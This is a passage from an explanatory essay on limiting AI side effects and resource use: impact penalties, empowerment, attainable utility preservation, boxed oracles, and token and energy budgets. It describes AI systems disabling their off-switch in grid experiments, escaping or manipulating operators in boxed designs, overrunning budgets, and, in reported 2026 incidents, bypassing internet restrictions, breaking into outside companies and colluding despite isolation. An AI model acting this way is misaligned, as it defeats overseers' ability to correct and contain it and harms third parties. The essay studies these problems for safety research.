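optimisation power = −log₂(share)

If the AI in the example gets its fourth choice out of 1,024, its optimisation power is 8 bits, the same as the narrowing. But if the four remaining outcomes were in the middle of its ranking, the narrowing would still be 8 bits, while the optimisation power would be only about 1 bit.

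Narrowing can be measured without knowing the AI's goals, but it is a poor measure of harm. Suppose a million people each have an independent 10 percent chance of catching a disease. The uncertainty about who will fall ill is about 470,000 bits. An AI could reduce this to zero by giving everyone a fully protective vaccine or by infecting everyone, and a penalty on narrowing would be the same in both cases.

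A penalty on reducing uncertainty might not apply to an AI that causes disorder. If 10,000 electricity substations each have a 99 percent chance of working at noon tomorrow, the total uncertainty is about 800 bits. Sabotage that leaves each with an even chance of working raises it to 10,000 bits. The designer could penalize increases too, but a penalty on changes in either direction would also apply to an engineer's AI that repairs the damaged grid and makes it predictable again.

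Optimisation power is a better measure of deliberate sabotage. Suppose the AI wants the grid to fail, and a failure that bad would have had a one in a million chance without the AI. Weighting outcomes by their probability without the AI gives about 20 bits, however many ways the substations could fail. Accidental damage wouldn't count, though, because it doesn't serve the AI's preferences. Useful work can also need far more bits than sabotage. The strawberry described earlier, with 20 million cells at 1,000 bits each, would take about 20 billion bits to specify, so a limit high enough to allow the strawberry would be far too high to prevent the blackout.

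The mathematics has a further difficulty. The usual way to compare two predictions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(w|on) log₂ [P(w|on) / P(w|off)]

where the sum runs over every possible world w. A world in which the AI is on has zero probability if the AI is off, so the ratio is infinite and every plan gets an infinite penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using a bounded measure instead, but don't know whether any would work. The sum of the squared differences in probability is one candidate. Since no world has the AI both on and off, this equals

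Σ P(w|on)² + Σ P(w|off)²

The second term is the same for every plan, and the first grows as the predictions become more concentrated. But the atoms in even a tightly controlled world can be arranged in an astronomical number of ways, so both terms are practically zero unless the designer first applies coarse-graining. Coarse-graining also removes the infinity, as long as every group of worlds remains possible with the AI off. In both cases, the designer must again choose which variables matter.

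### How many things the AI could do

Another group of measures counts the options that an AI has at a given moment. *Empowerment* is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into a later state of the world. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) credits the idea to a 2005 paper by Klyubin and colleagues, and defines it as a channel capacity, the same quantity that engineers use for the most information a telephone line can carry:

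E = max [H(S′) − H(S′|A)]

A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the later state, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. The expression in brackets is the uncertainty about the later state minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the actions.

If nothing in the world is random, an agent's empowerment E is the logarithm of the number of different states it can reach. A robot on an open grid that can step in four directions or stay still can reach five squares in one turn (2.3 bits) and 13 squares in two turns (3.7 bits). In a corner, it can reach only three squares in one turn (1.6 bits). A drifting boat whose position depends only on the wind has an empowerment of zero, even if nobody can predict where it will go.

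*Causal entropic forces*, which Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed in 2013, use a similar idea in the language of physics. They imagined a force that pushes a system towards states from which it could follow many different paths:

F = T_c ∇S_c

S_c is the entropy of the possible paths over a chosen period, ∇S_c is the direction and steepness of its increase, and T_c sets the strength of the force. In a simulation, this force made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and balance it, a position from which many motions are possible. The formula resembles thermodynamics, but T_c is not a temperature that a thermometer could measure, and S_c describes future paths instead of present heat. S_c also includes paths determined only by chance, so the boat could have high path entropy but no empowerment.

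Researchers usually want agents to increase these quantities. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning, considered penalizing empowerment instead. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) explains the intuition that an agent with more control over the world tends to have larger side effects.

The 2016 paper also identified serious problems with the idea. A button that can cut off power to a million homes gives an AI at most one bit of empowerment, because the AI can only press it or not. If somebody writes down everything an AI does, the AI has a lot of empowerment, even if nobody reads the notes. And an AI might smash a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later.

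Turner and his co-authors object that empowerment also depends too much on how designers encode the actions. If a robot's hand accepts one of two commands each second, one second of action can carry at most 1 bit. If the designers describe the same hand by 1,024 finger positions, one second of action could carry 10 bits, although what the hand can destroy hasn't changed.

Control and success are related, though. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) cites a result that empowerment sets a minimum for an agent's average reward if rewards are spread uniformly over the possible states. People's goals don't meet this condition, since most people care far more about whether a million homes have electricity than about which of a thousand positions a robot's finger is in.

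### Keeping other goals within reach

Alexander Turner's alternative is to stop counting states and measure how well the AI could pursue various goals. This is attainable utility preservation, which Armstrong tested with his robots on a grid. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which the AI doesn't have to pursue. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the AI could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The penalty adds up how much each of these values differs from its value if the AI does nothing, which ∅ denotes:

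Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The AI then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Here R is the reward for its actual task, which corresponds to u in the earlier formula, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Scale(s) is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), which makes the result independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

This penalty counts lost free energy, although its definition doesn't refer to energy. Suppose an AI has a battery with 100 kWh in it and three auxiliary goals: pumping water, lighting a greenhouse and moving a vehicle. The value of each goal is proportional to the battery's charge and equals 1 when the battery is full. If the AI uses 60 kWh on its task, each value falls to 0.4. The penalty is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and dividing by the scale of 3 gives 0.6. The 60 kWh still exist as warmth in the surroundings, but the AI can't use them for anything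 else. A project that used up a planet's free energy would have an enormous penalty for the same reason. The penalty also counts gained options, so if the AI instead takes a second battery and doubles all three values from 1 to 2, the scaled penalty is 1.

Measuring ability also avoids some of the problems caused by chaos. If an AI's action changes next month's weather from one ordinary pattern to another, the AI can still pump about as much water as before.

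### Five small worlds

The first experiments on this method are now mainly of historical interest, because their worlds had only dozens of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli built five grids, each testing for one kind of mistake. In one, a robot could reach its goal fastest by pushing a crate into a corner where nothing could retrieve it. In another, it could reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch. The others tested whether it would bump into a person, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or interfere with a moving pallet that a person was waiting for.

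The researchers used 30 randomly chosen auxiliary goals and set λ to 0.67. The full method passed all five tests. An ordinary learner without a penalty passed two. Relative reachability, an earlier method that penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach, passed three. Five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in the crate world, which suggests that actions that spoil one goal tend to spoil many others.

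When the penalty covered only losses in the robot's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, the robot disabled its off-switch, because staying on increased that ability. It also disabled the switch when the penalty compared acting with doing nothing only one step ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives one point for every turn the robot stays on, and each later turn counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. Disabling the switch now is then worth 250 points. Doing nothing this turn is worth 249, since the robot could still disable the switch next turn. The penalty is therefore 1 point instead of about 250. The full method avoided this by predicting what would happen if the robot kept doing nothing for several turns.

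In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested agents in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which living cells spread and die according to simple rules. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from images of the game. They measured side effects by how far the agent disturbed patterns of green cells. On the task with randomly spreading cells, their agent earned 111 percent of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39 percent of its side effects. A simpler agent, which was penalized for every cell that differed from its initial state, usually earned no reward on this task. This supports measuring options instead of states when much of the world changes by itself.

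The results on the other tasks were weaker. On one, the method removed only a quarter of the side effects, and on another it removed 37 percent but earned less reward than the ordinary agent. The simpler penalty on changed cells prevented more side effects in both tasks, where little moved unless the agent disturbed it. The researchers tested the agents only on the levels used for training. When they made λ too large, the agent stopped moving.

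Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, doubt that such methods would work where ordinary movements have large, chaotic consequences. A strong penalty would stop the AI from acting, and a weak one would allow harmful effects as well as harmless ones. They add that the AI shouldn't solve this problem by predicting less, since it needs good predictions to avoid harm. They also note that comparing an action with doing nothing for one turn removes even the useful reasons to undo an effect, because closing a door doesn't reduce the penalty for having opened it.

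Later versions change what goes into the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from other evaluators, partly because the original method requires the AI to learn the best achievable result for every goal. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalizes only negative changes, which makes sense for avoiding damage but resembles the version in which the AI disabled the off-switch.

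### Whose options count

The main criticism of attainable utility preservation is that it measures the AI's own abilities. Naiff and Goel conclude from Armstrong's second robot that, in general, building a successor can help an AI avoid a penalty for gaining abilities, but not a penalty for losing them. They also warn that an AI that becomes powerful can have large effects and still keep its other goals within reach, because it has so many ways to act.

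An AI can also damage other people's options without changing its own. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this criticism briefly when it compares the method with rules that protect other people from harm. Suppose an AI with its own generator shuts down a city's power supply. If its auxiliary goals are pumping water and lighting a greenhouse on its own site, it can pursue both as well as before, so the penalty is zero. Goals that involve the city would make the penalty greater than zero, but the designers would have to think of them or hope that random goals cover them.

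The obvious repair is to measure people's options. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines a person's empowerment in a world shared with a robot as the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to later states, given how the robot behaves. The definition allows the person to react to events as they happen. Cutting off the city's power would lower the residents' empowerment whether the AI or its successor did it. However, a choice among a thousand television channels counts for 10 bits, while a choice of whether to have electricity counts for only 1. An AI that protected only the total number of bits could take away the choice about electricity and make up the loss with more television channels. Weighting the options by how much people value them would prevent this, but the designers would then need to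 know a good deal about what people value.

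## Budgets set by meters, hardware and plain instructions

Households and electricity companies agree to use a meter reading in kilowatt-hours for billing, without settling what it means to consume energy. Someone could limit an AI the same way, by fitting its power supply with a meter and a switch that cuts the power at 100 kWh. The switch would work even if nobody could say which energy flows the AI is responsible for.

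Another option is to state the budget in plain language. If a parent gives a child £10 to spend at a fair, neither wonders whether the electricity that runs the rides counts. An AI that understands English might understand "use no more than 100 kWh" just as easily.

These two kinds of budget are the best practical replies to the objections about definitions. They work because neither counts everything the AI influences as its own consumption. How useful they are depends on what they still cover and whether the AI keeps to them.

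### Seven things to count

| Unit | What someone counts | Where the count stops | What it bounds | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metered electricity | Kilowatt-hours through a cable | The meter | Heat and computing on that supply | Other machines, stored energy |
| Chip-hours | Chips reserved × hours | The reserved cluster | Energy, up to the chips' maximum power × hours | What the chips compute, anything off the cluster |
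| Operations | Additions and multiplications | The chips with counters | Size of the calculation | Better algorithms, uncounted chips |
| Tokens | Pieces of text a model reads or writes | The model's interface | Length of the model's reasoning | Programs that the text starts |
| Money | Charges to an account | The account | Paid services, including rented machines | Free services, other people's spending |
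| Elapsed time | Hours on a clock | The start and stop times | How long the run lasts | How many machines run at once, later effects |
| Bits of output | Size of the answer | The agreed channel | How many different answers are possible | Computing inside, what readers do |

People can limit computing by electricity, chip-hours, operations or tokens, and can convert roughly between them. In NVIDIA's Rubin data centre, each chip accounts for 2.5 kilowatts of the site's power, so 100 kWh is enough for 40 chip-hours, or about 200 million tokens. Unlike an energy cap, a limit on operations doesn't loosen as chips become more efficient.

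An electricity meter measures how much energy a customer uses but doesn't show what the customer is computing. Hydro-Québec, the Canadian province's electricity company, has a separate rate for businesses that devote at least 50 kilowatts of capacity to cryptocurrency mining, so it relies on customers to declare what they use the electricity for. It can apply different charges if it later finds that a declaration was wrong.

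Researchers count tokens differently. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) counts everything the model reads and writes at each call. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) counts only what it writes. Suppose an agent makes ten calls, reading 1,000 tokens at the first, writing 500 at each, and rereading everything so far at every later call. It writes 5,000 tokens in total, but reads and writes 37,500. A bigger gap is that neither count covers what the tokens set off, such as a program that runs for a week after a 20-token command.

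An agent can also do more within each unit that a budget counts. Lamb and colleagues limited some agents to a fixed number of steps, where a step is one turn of writing and running code. Their prompt advised making several calls to other software in one step. Agents that had learned to respect the limit made about 1.9 calls per step when they had ten steps, and about 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. This behaviour was sensible and the test was harmless, but the tight limit restricted the agents' activity less than you would expect from the number of steps.

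A budget in money covers more than one in the other units because it counts anything with a price. If the AI rents a second machine, the rent comes out of its budget, but the meter on its own cable doesn't record the energy that machine uses. However, the energy used per dollar varies widely. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $10 buys 100 kWh of electricity. If the AI spends the $10 on another company's model at $5 per million tokens, it gets two million tokens, which take about 1 kWh to produce.

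A time limit alone hardly restricts energy. In 72 hours, one 10-kilowatt server can use 720 kWh, and a thousand can use 720,000 kWh. Experimenters therefore often combine time with another limit. In September 2026, Epoch AI ran a test on unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with limits of $300 or 72 hours per problem. At $5 per million tokens, $300 buys 60 million tokens, or about 30 kWh of computing.

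*Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn their abilities into reusable programs that take few resources to run, combines even more limits. Each agent gets one A100 chip, eight processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. It may call one named language model, and its token allowance includes the tokens used to run the agent itself. Different kinds of token are weighted differently. The test stops when the agent runs out of either time or tokens. The agent also has internet access, so the hardware limit doesn't cover computing it might do on other people's machines. To limit this, the test blocks certain resources and tells the agent not to get around the blocks.

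An output limit restricts what leaves the machine, but not what happens inside it. An answer of N bits can take 2ᴺ forms. One bit is enough for a yes or no, and 1,000 bits can hold about 125 characters of ordinary text. Such a limit keeps an AI from sending a long blueprint or a persuasive essay, but a one-bit answer can still decide whether a government builds a dam.

The designer also has to watch for channels outside the agreed one. If the AI can answer at any second within an hour, its choice of time can carry up to log₂ 3,600, or about 12, more bits. Reading the answer at a fixed time removes that channel.

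### One hour in a sealed box

In the 2012 discussion of reduced impact, Paul Christiano described a design that limits an AI's space, time and output without defining energy:

1. Put the AI in a well-insulated box. Give it a goal and a register, which is a small piece of memory for its answer.
2. Send its actions through a switch that a random quantum event controls. In one case the actions take effect, and in the other they do nothing.
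3. Penalize the AI according to how much the world outside the box differs between the two cases over the next hour.
4. After 30 minutes, destroy everything in the box except the register.
5. After an hour, take out the register and read the answer.

If the box has a 10-kilowatt supply and no battery, the AI can't draw more than 5 kWh in its 30 minutes, and nobody has to decide whether the sunlight behind the electricity counts. The commenter wedrifid listed an energy allocation and some stray radiation among the few things that could cross the walls. The commenter added that the box would keep the AI from taking over other computers for extra processing, but would also cut the AI off from outside information.

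Christiano kept the impact penalty because an AI told to maximize some reward signal within the hour might otherwise break out of its box and kill everyone to secure the signal. He called this approach a formalization of "stay in the box", but doubted that anyone could define the inside of the box, or the events of the next hour, precisely enough for an AI.

The AI could also leave something outside that waits an hour before acting. Christiano thought this would be difficult, because the AI would have to put it there without any predictable effect on the outside world before the hour ended. That seems right for a machine or a copied program, provided the penalty covers the traces it leaves. His argument doesn't apply to the AI's answer, which has no effect until someone reads it.

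Christiano was very skeptical about preventing the AI from choosing a harmful answer. wedrifid objected that the AI would have no reason to choose a harmful answer if it cared only about correct answers and about nothing after the hour. Another participant replied that in practice people would give the AI an imperfect goal, and it would use its answer to pursue that goal.

The disagreement depends on who grades the answer and when. A program inside the box can check a mathematical proof within the hour, so the AI gains nothing by influencing the proof's later readers. But a person probably has to judge whether a research plan is good, which gives the AI a reason to influence that person.

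### When the operator opens the door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a reinforcement learner, a system that learns to choose actions that earn reward. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the system shows the operator a text of limited length, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the system gets zero reward for any remaining steps. Otherwise, the episode ends at a time limit.

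The system chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode. It can't affect anything outside until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it cares about, so taking over the world would earn it nothing. This design removes the AI's incentive to acquire outside resources instead of setting an energy budget. A second machine in another building can't raise its score, however much electricity that machine uses.

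However, the system has to learn how its rewards work. It might conclude that its reward is the number the operator types, or the number in a memory cell on the computer. Both explanations fit everything it has seen so far. But if the reward is the number in the memory cell, the system might gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later tampers with the cell.

Cohen and colleagues try to make the system favour the harmless explanation by penalizing explanations that need a lot of memory during an episode. An explanation that uses ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to

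βˡ

where l in the exponent is the same number ℓ, and β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, an explanation that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight. Keeping track of the outside world should take more memory than keeping track of one room, so the system should come to treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

They prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that the system eventually settles permanently on harmless explanations approaches 1. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate but dangerous explanation needs more memory than the true one. Their evidence for this assumption is only suggestive. Among successful programs on a public leaderboard, those for larger simulated environments used more memory. They offer only an informal argument about the system's behaviour before it settles. Nobody could run the algorithm, because it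 would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

The operator rewards answers that seem convincing, so the system has no reason to give correct ones where the operator can't tell the difference. It might also use an answer to threaten damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this extremely dangerous, because the system can act outside only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving.

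But people ask an AI for answers because they want to act on them, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the operator might become the system's agent without knowing it. In this design, as in Christiano's, nothing limits the energy people use when they act on an answer. An operator might leave the room with a correct design for a smelter that could use more than 100 kWh every second.

### Checking the checks

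The endless series of checks that a commenter foresaw in the 2012 thread on oracle questions doesn't have to use much energy. If each check costs 1 percent as much as whatever it checks, the total for a task that uses E is

E × (1 + 0.01 + 0.01² + …) = E/0.99

A budget of 100 kWh then leaves 99 kWh for the task. If every check uses the same fixed amount of energy, the total energy used for checking grows without limit, and the objection holds.

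The reply in the thread, that many searches have an upper bound one can compute in advance, avoids the series altogether. Suppose an AI has to try every combination of 38 yes-or-no choices, and each try uses a thousandth of a joule. The search can't use more than

2³⁸ × 0.001 J = 2.7 × 10⁸ J

which is 76 kWh. It took one multiplication to work this out, and the AI can start without checking anything later. With 40 choices the bound is 305 kWh, so the AI would have to narrow the search or agree to stop early.

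The word "many" in the reply is necessary. A search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture may never end, and there is no general method for determining which programs will stop. An outside limit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the program. If a supply can deliver at most 10 kilowatts and a timer disconnects it after ten hours, the machine can't draw more than 100 kWh from that supply, whatever program it runs. The timer's own consumption is small and known in advance.

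Outside control also removes the AI's reason to keep checking its energy use. If the power goes off at the limit, the AI doesn't need to be certain that it has stayed within the budget.

The timing of the count matters, though. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases in which language-model agents overran their budgets and tests several kinds of protection. One, a gateway between the agent and the model, records the cost of each call only after the call returns. It can block the next call but not the one that crosses the limit, so the average overshoot equalled the cost of that one call. If an agent makes 100 calls at once, the gateway could let them all through.

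The solution is to reserve, before each call, the most tokens it could use. Nabi and colleagues' program adds up the tokens already used, the estimated length of the next input and 512 tokens for output, and blocks the call if the sum exceeds the limit. Because the input length is an estimate, a response can occasionally still go over, in which case the program ends the run without marking the response.

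### Understanding a limit and keeping it

An AI that understands English will probably understand what the words in an energy budget mean. A capable language model can work out that the sunlight that generated the electricity doesn't count, and that running a copy of itself on another meter's power would defeat the purpose. It could ask about cases people disagree about, such as idle servers. Ordinary understanding solves much of the problem of defining "consumed".

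Understanding a limit doesn't give anyone a reason to keep to it. Most drivers who speed past a sign know what it means. An AI that knows what its operators meant by 100 kWh may also know which violations they would notice. It needs to be trained to prefer leaving a task unfinished to exceeding its budget. It also needs a rough estimate of how much energy it has used and how much more it will need.

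Nabi and colleagues tested how an agent responds to a limit that is stated but not enforced. They gave an open model 136 small programs to repair, four times each. With no stated limit, it used an average of 10,088 tokens per run. When the prompt stated a budget of 1,532 tokens, the average was 9,281, about six times the budget. Most of those tokens came from 121 of the 544 runs, which continued until they hit a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens.

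Enforcing the limit without mentioning it cut the average to 630 tokens and the share of successful repairs from 73.5 to 53.5 percent. When the prompt included the enforced limit, the average was 609 tokens, compared with 602 when the prompt instead contained an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

This is weaker evidence about obedience than it seems, because the prompt for the unenforced budget mentioned the budget and what counted towards it but included no instruction to stay within it. Nabi and colleagues tested a direct instruction only when the limit was already enforced. They also cite earlier studies in which a stated token budget shortened a model's reasoning on single questions with little loss of accuracy.

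Clearer information had a larger effect in a test with prices. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, gave agents 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 units and a choice of tools that cost 5 to 50 units per use. Without price information, GPT-4.1 mini went over budget in 65.5 percent of tasks and GPT-5 nano in 75.3 percent. When the prompt gave the prices and kept track of spending, the rate fell to 32.8 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and 12.4 percent for GPT-5 nano.

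Liu and colleagues attribute the overspending to repeated retries and unproductive exploration, which seems more like poor planning than defiance. When they added a program that predicted how much of the budget the agent's plan would use and blocked steps that would exceed it, neither model went over budget. The share of tasks that GPT-4.1 mini solved rose from 30.9 to 63.8 percent, so an outside limit doesn't always make an agent less useful.

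Lamb and colleagues come closest to separating whether an agent understands its budget from whether it is motivated to stay within it. They told every agent its total and remaining budget at each turn, and varied only the training. Before training, the larger of their two models stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its attempts. Compliance was still weak after training that rewarded only task completion. Training that penalized overspending improved compliance substantially, including on budgets and tasks the agents hadn't seen.

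Some of this improvement may be skill, since the agents also learned to do more in each step. Comparing two of the rewards isolates the effect of the incentive better. One gave zero to any attempt that went over budget, so an agent that expected to fail lost nothing by overspending. The other gave −1, which made failing within budget better than succeeding over budget. The −1 reward generally produced the highest compliance of any reward tested, though none made compliance perfect. But its rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below the best method's, compared with 3.3 points below for the reward that gave zero.

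Even a well-motivated agent can misjudge what it needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) let five leading models work without a limit, then replayed each attempt and asked the model at every turn how much more it would use. Every model underestimated more often than it overestimated in all four test environments. In attempts that failed, the models still mostly predicted success after using 60 percent of the budget, and usually recognised the failure only in the last fifth. Stopping when a model declared its task impossible cut token use in failed attempts by 28 to 64 percent, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

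Tengxiao Liu and others studied search agents in *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025). According to Lamb and colleagues, allowing more tool calls didn't improve results by itself, but telling large models how many calls remained could help when they also planned and checked their work. None of these studies measured a budget in kilowatt-hours. An agent would find energy harder to track than tokens because it usually has no access to the meter. The tests of compliance used small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better.

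### Agents on other people's machines

The agents in those experiments exceeded an allowance that someone was tracking, but in several incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, agents used computers that no allowance covered. OpenAI reported in September that an agent in a training run had bypassed its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and tool use by its most capable models. The chatbot ran on another company's hardware, so a meter on the training run would have recorded almost none of its computing.

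In a larger incident in July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test was scored.

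Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. According to Anadolu Agency, software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

These cases show that the boundary of a practical budget can fail through an agent's actions or through a mistake by the people who set it up. A switch on the laboratory's power supply could have stopped the agents at a chosen number of kilowatt-hours, but not software already running on someone else's computers. The cases don't show how often agents leave their assigned machines, because the companies disclosed the failures without a comparable count of uneventful runs. At least two of the cases also arose in cybersecurity tests, where agents are supposed to attack something.
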